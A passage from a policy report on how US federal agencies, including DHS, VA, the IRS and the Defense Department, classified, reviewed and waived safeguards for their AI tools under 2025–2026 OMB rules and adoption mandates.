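The other two concern nursing scholarships and the sites where recipients may work. The scholarship tool would read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not list it even as presumed high-impact, but the tool was still in pre-deployment and the department could reclassify it before using it.

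Listing an AI system at the wrong stage can matter as much as giving it the wrong risk label. One of HHS's two high-impact entries is iVeri-Fi, an identity-checking system at the agency that runs Medicare. HHS listed it as pre-deployment, but also wrote that a contractor had begun using it in 2024 and that it was already part of a system for eligibility workers. If staff were using it on real cases outside a certified pilot, it should have met the minimum practices by April.

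Friedler suggested to FedScoop that a simpler test would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would clearly cover the essay scorer and the benefits agency's fraud-ranking tool. It would also cover many minor tools, such as one that sorts attachments for a caseworker, so reviewers would have more work.

An agency that reports no high-impact AI uses has no safeguards to document, so the accuracy of that report matters. The Small Business Administration reported none. Its inspector general later called for better classification of these uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

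### A waiver for a tool outside the category

Agencies reported almost no waivers. Most did not mention them in their inventories, and a few listed a waiver as a possible answer but did not use it. The one waiver that FedScoop described came from the Energy Department, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department stated that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB.

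The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver, but the department still answered the other safeguard questions. Perhaps it first treated the tool as high-impact, granted the waiver, and later changed the classification. Staff may have picked the wrong answer from a list, or the laboratory may have chosen to apply the practices voluntarily and recorded the one it left out. Whatever the reason, this waiver does not show how agencies handle a high-impact tool that cannot meet a requirement.

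The small number of waivers fits the multitask model's prediction that busy officials will avoid reviews in ways that take less work than a waiver, such as finding that a tool is not high-impact. But waivers would also be rare if agencies had complied, since an agency that finishes all its reviews needs none. Some agencies may also have made waivers hard to get. The National Archives' compliance plan, for example, allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

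Poor reporting is another possibility. OMB requires an agency without active waivers or determinations to say so publicly, and leaving them out of an inventory does not meet that requirement. An agency that withholds a use from the public must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many practices are waived for each. OMB receives a report of every waiver, so it could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing the total.

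Among the tools FedScoop described, VA completed the questions for 90, which stayed in the category, while Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a total of three out of it in April. But all 90 belong to one department, and agencies had made most of the known reclassifications earlier, when they prepared their 2025 inventories. By April, the deadline no longer applied to many of the tools that might have missed it.

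### Agencies that posted nothing

The five silent departments had very different amounts to report. HHS listed no deployed high-impact tools, which may be why its data lacked answers about monitoring, appeals and public feedback. HealthLeaders contrasted that omission with the government's promise of more transparency. Commerce had left the high-impact category out of its inventory, so nobody outside the department could tell which tools the deadline covered.

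Justice and Homeland Security are the more serious cases. Together they had listed about 165 high-impact uses, more than a third of the government's total, though not all were fully deployed. In January, Justice could still report that operator training was in progress, but after April 3 it had to finish the training or switch the tools off. Justice did not update its inventory, so it is unclear which it did.

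A department that updated its inventory late may still have followed the rules on safeguards. It may have completed the assessments and been slow to post them, as VA possibly was in January. But if its old entries no longer matched its practice, it broke OMB's instruction to update the inventory.

### Homeland Security before and after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more than 200 active uses of AI at the start of 2026, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that DHS classed 51 of them as high-impact. Another 46 were presumed high-impact but found not to be, many of them at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

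One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only standardized address data and that this data is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone. An address can determine which house officers visit, even though it does not determine whether they may arrest someone, so an error could send them to the wrong home. The classification therefore depends on whether the relevant action is the arrest or the visit.

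DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Agents use this phone app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and government systems then search for matching records. DHS's entry for the app in the January inventory gives May 20, 2025 as the date ICE began using it. The entry lists testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, a fail-safe and appeals as in progress. The answer under operator training refers to monitoring protocols instead, which suggests someone filled in the form carelessly, unless an outside website introduced the error when copying the data.

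The app came into use about seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. The one-year grace period therefore let ICE use it on people while still working on tests that are supposed to come before deployment. By April 3, ICE had been doing so for more than ten months. ICE also wrote that CBP owns the matching models and that ICE did not test them. This arrangement complicates testing but doesn't excuse ICE from it, because OMB requires agencies to test even models they cannot inspect. In April, FedScoop still described the app as in use, and DHS had posted no update. Any safeguards ICE completed later could not protect the people agents had already scanned.

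In a less prominent example of the same sequence, ICE began using a résumé screener in January that scores job applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4, while pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and independent review were all unfinished. DHS still labeled the screener high-impact, a more cautious classification than Kupor recommended in August for many hiring tools. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that Kupor's reasoning resembled what several agencies had already written in their inventories.

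DHS updated its inventory in July 2026. It moved a tool for checking travelers' identities out of the high-impact category and deleted its answers about the tool's safeguards. DHS no longer had to give those answers, but OMB's form didn't require it to remove them. The Energy Department kept its safeguard answers for a tool at Los Alamos with the same lower classification. The deletion made it harder for the public to see whether DHS had kept up the safeguards after the rules stopped requiring them.

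The department also moved ICE's license plate tool, which scans plates to help investigators find relevant vehicle movements, back to the pilot stage. MeriTalk reported that in January the tool's impact assessment and independent evaluation were still under way and it had no adequate fail-safe. Returning an unfinished tool to a small trial can be a sensible response to the deadline, but it reduces the risk only if ICE cuts back its use, because a pilot can still affect people. Drivers whose plates a camera records would rarely have a chance to opt out.

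A correction about ICE's translation tool casts doubt on the development stages that agencies report for their AI tools. ICE had used the tool for a year before DHS listed it as in use. DHS's 2024 inventory had listed it as still in development and not rights-impacting, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Readers could not have discovered the error from the inventory. If other tools are listed with similar mistakes, counts of deployed high-impact uses are too low, and the deadline applied to more tools than agencies acknowledged.

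### The end of Hurricane Score

ICE used Hurricane Score to estimate which people in a monitoring program were most likely to abscond. The program lets immigrants live outside detention while their cases are pending, and nearly 200,000 people were enrolled in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The score drew on factors such as how many violations a person had, how long they had been in the program, and whether they had a travel document.

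Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief information officer, wrote that officers considered Hurricane Score along with other information and that the score did not itself decide detention, deportation or surveillance. Agencies later used similar reasoning to take many tools out of the high-impact category, but DHS still kept Hurricane Score there in January 2026, according to its *Hurricane Score* entry. DHS could evidently accept that a score may be a principal basis for a decision even when an officer makes the final choice. The same reasoning is the strongest argument for classing the fraud-ranking tool as high-impact.

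DHS later rewrote the entry and then retired the tool. The deadline may have worked as intended, with the agency giving up a risky system because it could not or did not want to meet the minimum practices. ICE might equally have found a replacement or lost interest in the score. OMB does not require agencies to explain why they retired a tool, and it lets them drop the tool after listing it in one more inventory, so the public record of Hurricane Score may soon end.

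In its update, DHS also moved one tool up into the high-impact category, which added requirements and brought no obvious benefit to the program using it. This change and the retirement of Hurricane Score suggest that officials reconsidered individual uses and were not only trying to avoid review, although more of the known changes reduced their work.

DHS had already downgraded some uses in 2024, before the White House turned toward adoption, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. The 2025 policy therefore did not start the practice, though it may have made downgrading easier or more attractive. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency.

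### Shutdowns and staff losses

A 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025 took up about an eighth of the year that agencies had to prepare. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that agencies were originally supposed to send their AI inventories to OMB by November 4 and publish them by December 2. OMB moved the publication date to January 28 but did not move the April deadline, so the time between publication and the deadline shrank from four months to about nine weeks.

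DHS then had a partial shutdown, which had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop reported on the deadline in April. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was no excuse, because the department had known the date for a year. The shutdowns probably slowed its reviews, but they do not explain why deployment ran ahead of review. ICE added 25 AI uses between July 2025 and January 2026, a period that includes the whole first shutdown, possibly because vendors could keep delivering software under existing contracts while the agency's reviewers were away.

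The longer shutdown also affected Labor, which reported full compliance, and VA, which published its 810 answers, so the lost weeks did not make the deadline impossible to meet. A second shutdown made the year harder for DHS than for Labor or VA, but Justice did not go through that one.

Staff losses may have done more lasting damage. HealthLeaders reported that HHS had thousands fewer employees than a year earlier, and the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington told FedScoop that funding and staffing were pressures across its work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department technology official on human oversight, which is one of the minimum practices. DHS also lost oversight capacity outside AI. GAO (2026) found that the department decided in October 2025 to dissolve the office that oversaw its major purchasing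 programs, and had restored at least one part of it by May 2026.

Staff cuts leave less time to review each tool even if nobody proposes a new one, so they could lead to thin or late assessments without any adoption mandate. The effects of the cuts and the mandate are difficult to separate because the administration promoted AI partly as a way to do the same work with fewer people. An agency that loses reviewers may also adopt more tools to cover for other lost staff, leaving it with more reviews to do in fewer hours. Comparing agencies with similar staff losses but different adoption plans could help isolate the effect of the mandate, but the inventories contain no staffing figures.

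### Enforcement since the deadline

OMB gave itself the power to check compliance by holding periodic accountability reviews, asking agencies to document their safeguards, and requesting the written findings agencies used to remove tools from the high-impact category. FedScoop's April report mentions no OMB action against an agency that missed the deadline. OMB may have pressed agencies in private, but an official deciding whether to finish a difficult review would have seen no public penalty for being late.

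OMB could use the next inventory to ask what happened to each tool. It does not appear to have published instructions for that inventory by early December 2026. Instructions may still exist, because OMB did not publish its June 2025 instructions either, and FedScoop obtained those independently. If the new form again limits the safeguard questions to fully deployed high-impact uses, DHS will not have to answer them for the traveler identity tool, or for the license plate tool as long as it remains a pilot.

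## What auditors and agency officials report

The inventories contain only what agencies chose to write about their AI. Auditors can also read internal documents and interview the people who made the decisions. GAO does this for Congress, and large departments have their own inspector general, an independent watchdog. Their reports since 2023 show that many gaps in review existed before the 2025 push for adoption. In one case, at VA's health service, officials linked a lack of safeguards to that push.

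### Gaps that existed before 2025

Agencies also appear to have fallen short under earlier rules, so adoption pressure may not have created the gaps. Langevin reports that Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in a 2023 study of federal AI directives, could verify fewer than 40 percent of the required actions and found that nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory although they evidently used machine learning.

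GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Only five of the 20 inventories had complete information for every use. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate entries, and two listed tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Agencies had also neglected work that would have helped adoption. OMB was still late with its guidance on removing barriers and preventing discrimination. OPM had not created or updated a job category for AI workers. If agencies had skipped safeguards to adopt AI faster, they would probably have finished these tasks first. Weak follow-up and a shortage of capable staff better explain the failures in both safeguards and adoption work.

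GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them and the other 16 had carried out none, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). At least three of the four were complete by July 2024, so agencies completed at most one more over the next year, which was split about evenly between the Biden and Trump administrations.

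The Department of Homeland Security had similar problems before M-25-21. In a fiscal 2024 report, GAO compared one of the department's cybersecurity tools, which detects personal information, with 11 recommended practices. The department had fully implemented four, partly implemented five, and not implemented two, including documenting where the tool's development data came from.

The DHS inspector general published a broader audit in early 2025. The auditors found no formal process for checking the data the department reported about its AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The department therefore had little evidence for its view that its AI met federal requirements. It had also initially left 66 AI uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov's *Law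 enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The auditors' main complaint was missing procedures. They recommended a risk management framework for AI, which the department had created by fall 2025.

Agencies' plans for complying with Young's 2024 memorandum also contained little detail on safeguards. Wang and colleagues read 42 of the plans and found that 37 agencies said they were setting up an internal AI governance body. But only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how these would work. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, also criticized the 2024 plans in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

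Adoption pressure in 2025 therefore cannot have created most of these gaps, though it may have widened them or made agencies slower to close them. Agencies also faced such pressure before 2025, since they had been under orders to reduce barriers to AI since 2019.

### Chat tools in VA's hospitals

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in the transcript of a visit and ask for a draft entry for the medical record. VA did not classify either tool as high-impact, so neither had to follow the minimum practices.

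The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) is based on policies, internal messages, meeting minutes, and interviews with leaders of the health service and the technology office. Inspectors worked from October 2025 to February 2026, with a break during the government shutdown.

VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an internal application where staff share prompts, the written instructions they give to a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarizing. Staff chose which prompts to share, so these figures show that clinical use occurred but not how common it was.

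The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes to illustrate the risk. It found invented content at a rate of 1.5 percent, and 44 percent of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were serious. The study did not test VA's own tools.

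VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the full set of safeguards, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring. VA evidently knew how to apply the minimum practices to software that writes medical notes. Its AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were more like search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages.

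VA's classification is defensible because a clinician who checks and corrects a draft may be exercising the kind of independent judgment that Kupor later described for hiring, and most uses of a general chat tool are harmless. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat, with tested prompts, to review interview transcripts and other evidence, then checked the results against the originals. They declared this use not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. But if the category depends on the use, VA should have assessed drafting medical records separately from ordinary office work.

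The inspectors concluded that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had influenced their decisions about oversight. Leaders described giving staff rapid access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One AI leader said the guidance was to minimize unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this view was consistent with Vought's memorandum, but objected that VA had neglected the memorandum's call for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

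This is the most direct evidence from a civilian agency that adoption pressure weakened review, because the officials gave that reason themselves. But it is only one case, and the inspectors did not say how many leaders shared this view or establish what VA would have done under Young's rules. The officials may also have cited White House policy to justify a decision they would have made anyway.

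The inspectors also found that two small teams, one in the health service and one under the Chief AI Officer, coordinated VA's work on AI in health care without a formal governance relationship. Neither team coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools. The center's AI lead had tried to make contact, but no joint working group resulted.

VA would also have had trouble noticing any harm. Its staff file about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. But the reporting form had no category for AI, and medical records weren't labeled when AI had helped write them, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that AI caused no harm. VA could count the 10,997 people who had been active on one of its AI discussion sites over 90 days, but not the errors its chat tools made. This kind of difference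 in what can be measured is central to the multitask model.

The inspectors issued an early warning in January 2026, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In response, VA added a patient safety representative to one of its AI committees and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. In May 2026, after seeing a draft of the full report, the health service agreed, partly "in principle", to write rules for clinical use of chat tools that include performance tests, impact assessments and monitoring. Its target date is April 2027, 15 months after the warning. VA's April 2026 inventory update, which gave answers for 90 high-impact tools, did not have to cover these chat tools.

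### Testing lost during purchases

Agencies buy much of their AI, so the contract terms can determine how much testing is possible. In 2026 GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases and interviewed officials at five agencies. It chose the purchases itself, so they illustrate problems but don't show how common those problems are.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials told GAO that they would have missed key deadlines if they had awarded a new contract, so they used an existing one. That contract did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve it. The deadlines led directly to less testing, but they may have come from the disaster program rather than from an AI policy. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

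Vendors can also add AI that an agency did not ask for. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot as an extra. GAO warned that agencies that acquire AI this way, without contract terms that cover it, may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time. A review process that begins when a manager proposes an AI tool could miss such an addition.

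GAO formally criticized the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration for not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, which they failed to do because their policies did not require it. FEMA staff, for example, noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might not have known. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require such records.

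Officials at all five agencies also said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. At VA, staff buying a tool to help process benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. At the federal cybersecurity agency, the shortage delayed purchasing work. The same experts can define what a tool must do, compare the bids and later check how well the tool performs, so a shortage slows adoption and weakens review. In the multitask model, hiring more of these experts would raise an agency's capacity for both tasks.

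### Losing the people who do the work

According to Langevin, 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025. The Biden administration had recruited at least 200 people in a campaign for AI talent, and many were still in their probationary period, when the government can dismiss employees more easily. The Trump administration also made deep cuts to digital teams, including the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps and 18F, a technology group at the General Services Administration. Langevin concluded that it had become hard to tell where the remaining AI expertise was. The Office of Personnel Management's newer programs mostly recruit people early in their careers, who are unlikely to replace the lost experience quickly.

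The tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is the best-documented case. Its active AI uses rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). Over the first year of Trump's second term, its staff shrank by 30 percent and its technology staff by 42 percent, according to FedScoop, citing the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. FedScoop also reported that another of the inspector general's memos gives a loss of 16 percent for the IT job classification, perhaps because it covers a different group of employees or a different period.

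The IRS has more AI uses and fewer staff, so it probably has less time for each review, unless few of the new tools are high-impact. Part of the growth in AI uses since 2022 may reflect better reporting, as it did at NASA.

GAO blamed the staff cuts for a shortage of people who could develop and support AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*. GAO also found that the IRS's AI inventory was incomplete. Even with a complete inventory, the public would learn little about many of these tools, because the IRS could withhold 65 of its 126 uses as sensitive or exempt as research. That leaves 61, the same number FedScoop counted in the Treasury's later public list.

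The tax inspector general focused more on procedures. Law360's *IRS Must Speed Up Adoption Of AI Governance, TIGTA Says* reported that the IRS had nearly 70 AI tools in use or development and needed to develop its governance procedures faster. In June 2026, the inspector general told the IRS to create a process for measuring the accuracy of the chat applications in its automated collection service (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

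The Department of Homeland Security also lost staff outside AI. GAO found that eight of the department's purchasing programs lost at least 20 percent of their staff in fiscal 2025, along with expertise and technical skills. The department therefore had fewer people to buy and oversee technology while it was quickly adding AI uses, though the figures do not show how many AI reviewers left.

### What officials say slows adoption

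Vought's memorandum is based partly on the idea that unnecessary requirements hold agencies back. For a July 2025 report on generative AI, GAO asked officials at 12 agencies what challenges they faced.

| Challenge | Agencies, out of 12 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 | Rules on cybersecurity, privacy and technology purchases |
| Technical resources | 8 | Too little access to advanced computing |
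| Funding | 7 | The cost of hiring experts |
| Hiring and training | 6 | Competition from private companies |
| Keeping their own AI policies current | 6 | New products appear faster than staff can revise the rules |
| Bias and reliability | 5 | Plausible but false answers |
| Strict data security rules | 5 | Limits on research in some areas |
| Delays in buying commercial tools | 3 | Waiting for a security authorization |

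The first line supports the administration's complaint, but most of the policies officials described were not AI safeguards. The delays at the General Services Administration, NASA and VA came from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. VA officials also said privacy policy can prevent them from sharing information with other agencies. GAO did not list impact assessments or independent reviews among the challenges, although it began its work in June 2024, when Young's stricter rules were in force.

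Agencies' own plans also suggest that Young's safeguards were not a major obstacle to adopting AI. In *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, FedScoop compared about 20 of the compliance plans due in September 2025 with those of the previous year. Agencies reported nearly the same obstacles in both years: poor or inaccessible data, inadequate computing systems, and shortages of skills and money. The Social Security Administration, for example, named both data and computing systems. If the safeguards had been a major obstacle, agencies should have reported some relief after Vought cut them. However, the plans came out only about five months after his memorandum, and a few agencies had reused much of their earlier wording.

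Some officials complained that paperwork was delaying tools. The Energy Department said its staff could not use the latest AI tools because the services were still awaiting FedRAMP authorization. The Transportation Department said its security and compliance processes "create friction". Senior VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, partly because approval alone can take up to a year. Many of the delayed tools may have been harmless, but a security check still serves a purpose when a cloud service will hold government data. Cutting the AI impact assessment would not shorten the wait for a contract or a security authorization.

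There is also modest evidence that testing helps agencies adopt AI well. The General Services Administration runs performance tests on leading models, and its officials told GAO they need the results to judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. VA retired a suicide prevention tool called SoKAT in 2023 after deciding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Both agencies used evaluations to spend money more sensibly, though neither example proves that review speeds up adoption.

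Low prices now give agencies another reason to adopt AI before reviewing it. AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offered agencies their models for $1 or less for a year under agreements with the General Services Administration. When a chat tool costs almost nothing, staff time for testing and training becomes a large part of the expense, and managers may find that time harder to justify.

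### Unclear rules and missing plans

Some problems come from the rules themselves. By July 2025, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements that were government-wide or had government-wide effects. Langevin has found that agencies and vendors struggle to combine AI guidance with older purchasing rules, especially when deciding at what stage to assess risk. In March 2026, GAO reported that OMB's AI guidance did not fully address the main privacy risks, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*. That conclusion is a judgment about the guidance, based on a panel of experts, and not a finding that a particular agency had mishandled data.

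Agencies also published fewer plans in 2025 than in 2024. FedScoop found neither a compliance plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, and it found only a strategy for two others. In 2024, all 24 had posted compliance plans within a few weeks of the deadline, according to Wang and colleagues. The government shutdown, which began the day after the 2025 deadline, explains at least part of the difference. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned it when FedScoop asked about their missing documents.

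Agencies that had plans described quite different methods for identifying high-impact AI. The Energy Department had a working group and a checklist. The Transportation Department had a committee on safety, rights and security that advised its Chief AI Officer, and a database for tracking decisions and waivers. Several smaller agencies reported no high-impact uses and described only briefly how they would recognize one.

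In April 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology, which advocates stronger safeguards, announced a retrospective by Anex-Ries (2026) on the first year of the new rules. The center reported that agencies were adopting AI rapidly but often faced fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures. It described the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". That description fits VA, which completed its inventory answers while its chat tools had no comparable safeguards. Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025) reported that, within two weeks of M-25-21's release, civil rights advocates were saying the administration's promises on privacy did not match reality. That criticism came too early to be about the effects of M-25-21.

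### The limits of officials' own accounts

Officials know things about delays and workloads that inventories don't record, but they have reasons to be selective about what they report. They write compliance plans for publication, under leaders who want more AI, so a Chief AI Officer is unlikely to write in one that the agency cut a test short to please the White House. An official who wants fewer rules has a reason to exaggerate the delay those rules cause.

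GAO's table shows how many agencies mentioned each challenge, not how much delay each one caused. An agency that waited a week for a security authorization would count the same as one that waited a year. Officials at the 10 agencies said existing policy might not account for generative AI or could present obstacles, which is a weaker claim than saying it had stopped a project.

Wang and colleagues promised anonymity to the Chief AI Officers they interviewed, which may have made the officers more candid, but they finished their study before the 2025 rules. Auditors can check what officials tell them against meeting minutes and messages, but auditors' access is also limited. OMB, which wrote the rules and receives the agencies' reports, declined to meet GAO for its review of federal AI requirements.

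Seventeen of the 20 plans from 2025 discussed how the agency would grant waivers, but no agency reported having approved one. Labor, VA and two smaller agencies said they had found no AI use that needed a waiver. Most of the others described a process without saying whether anyone had used it.

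## The Defense Department's adoption targets and its power to waive rules

Civilian agencies have general orders to adopt AI, but the Defense Department has numerical targets. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, set them in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, and also created a board that can waive many of the department's own rules (Department of War, 2026). The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, although only Congress can change its name officially. The department issued two other memoranda that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

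### What Hegseth ordered

The clearest target is to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to make arrangements with vendors that would allow this, and he made it a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. A defense official who spends 60 days testing a new model will therefore miss a target, while a civilian official who spends the same time on the fraud-ranking tool will not.

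Hegseth also named seven "pace-setting projects". They range from AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks to GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial chat tools. Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration and must report monthly on its progress, including how fast it deploys AI. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact.

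The department will also base future funding "principally" on the office's measurements of how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding too. Usage is much easier to count than careful testing, so this is close to the kind of reward that causes problems in the multitask model. The measure of mission impact could encourage testing if it counted errors, but Hegseth did not say what it should include.

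He then called for an end to "blockers" and listed data sharing, security authorization, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing rules themselves as a possible obstacle, though he could have meant obstacles to testing. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth promised in a speech three days later to take a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress".

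The memorandum's most quoted claim is that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment. If he meant what AI researchers mean, making a system pursue the goals its users intend, he accepted less certainty about how a model behaves. If he meant what managers mean, getting several offices to agree, he accepted deployment before every office had approved. Either meaning makes it harder for a reviewer to ask for more time.

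### How far the department has kept to its targets

Before a model can run on a military network, an official must authorize it as secure. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy officer, reports that authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The department would aim to deploy a model released on March 1 by March 31, but even a three-month authorization would last until the end of May. By then the company might have released a newer version.

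Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe even longer delays, with single authorizations that can take 12 to 18 months. They propose giving models that change often a provisional authorization and then monitoring them continuously. They would speed up the security check but keep a separate, independent requirement to evaluate whether the model does what its vendor claims, because a secure model can still misidentify a truck.

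GenAI.mil has not met the pace Hegseth wanted. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and in January he said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join "later this month". Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both had passed the security level for sensitive unclassified data, so the department did not simply skip that check to meet the target. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors have access to the site, though that figure does not measure how many use it.

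The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. A missed deadline can result from reviewers holding firm, but also from poor data, slow contracts or a shortage of engineers. The department moved quickly, however, on the most highly classified networks, where in May it raised the number of authorized vendors of advanced models from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

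### The Barrier Removal Board and the civilian waiver

Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". This power is much broader than a civilian Chief AI Officer's. The department also has an older waiver for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The three waiver powers compare as follows.

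| | Civilian AI waiver | Barrier Removal Board | Autonomous weapons waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The board | The deputy secretary of defense |
| Grounds | Higher overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | None stated | Urgent military need |
| Scope | One or more minimum practices, for one system | Any requirement not set by statute, with no limit to one system | The special review of a weapon system |
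| Time limit | Yearly recertification | None stated | None stated, but Congress must learn the expected duration |
| Who must be told | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary | Nobody outside the department | The congressional defense committees within 30 days, with reasons |

As written, the board's authority could cover a whole class of AI at once. For example, the board could drop a testing rule for every language model on GenAI.mil without assessing the risks of each one. In practice, it may work more narrowly. Courtney describes the board as handling obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and criticizes it for offering no standing procedure for one military service to accept a model that another has already certified.

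Some of the rules the board may be able to waive protect against serious errors. A 2024 manual from the department's operational testing office, cited by Courtney, requires test data independent of the data the contractor used for training. Otherwise a model can score well by recognizing examples from its training data. A program manager in a hurry might see this requirement as a blocker, and the board could presumably waive it because it comes from a manual.

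Hegseth can delegate only his own authority, so the board presumably cannot set aside an order from the president or a rule that OMB has made binding on the department. A waiver also does not change the law of war. Among civilian agencies, the nearest equivalent is the waiver clause in the Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 policy. That clause alarmed experts, according to Wilkinson.

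The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, sets conditions on exceptions that Hegseth's memorandum does not set for waiving a testing rule. It requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against Trump's AI policy. An exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

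### Checks that Congress made mandatory

The board cannot waive a statute. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites one that requires field tests of weapons, equipment and munitions "under realistic combat conditions". The requirement clearly matters for an autonomous drone, but it may not cover a chat tool that drafts supply plans.

Congress added requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defense policy law. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his memorandum.

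| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress about each waiver of the autonomous weapons policy | 30 days after the waiver |
| 1512 | Write a security policy for AI systems | June 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop security standards for AI contractors | Progress report in June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models | Team by June 2026, method by June 2027 |
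| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | January 2028 |
| 1534 | Create a task force on isolated environments where staff can try out AI | April 2026 |
| 1535 | Create a committee of senior officials on advanced AI | April 2026, with a report in January 2027 |

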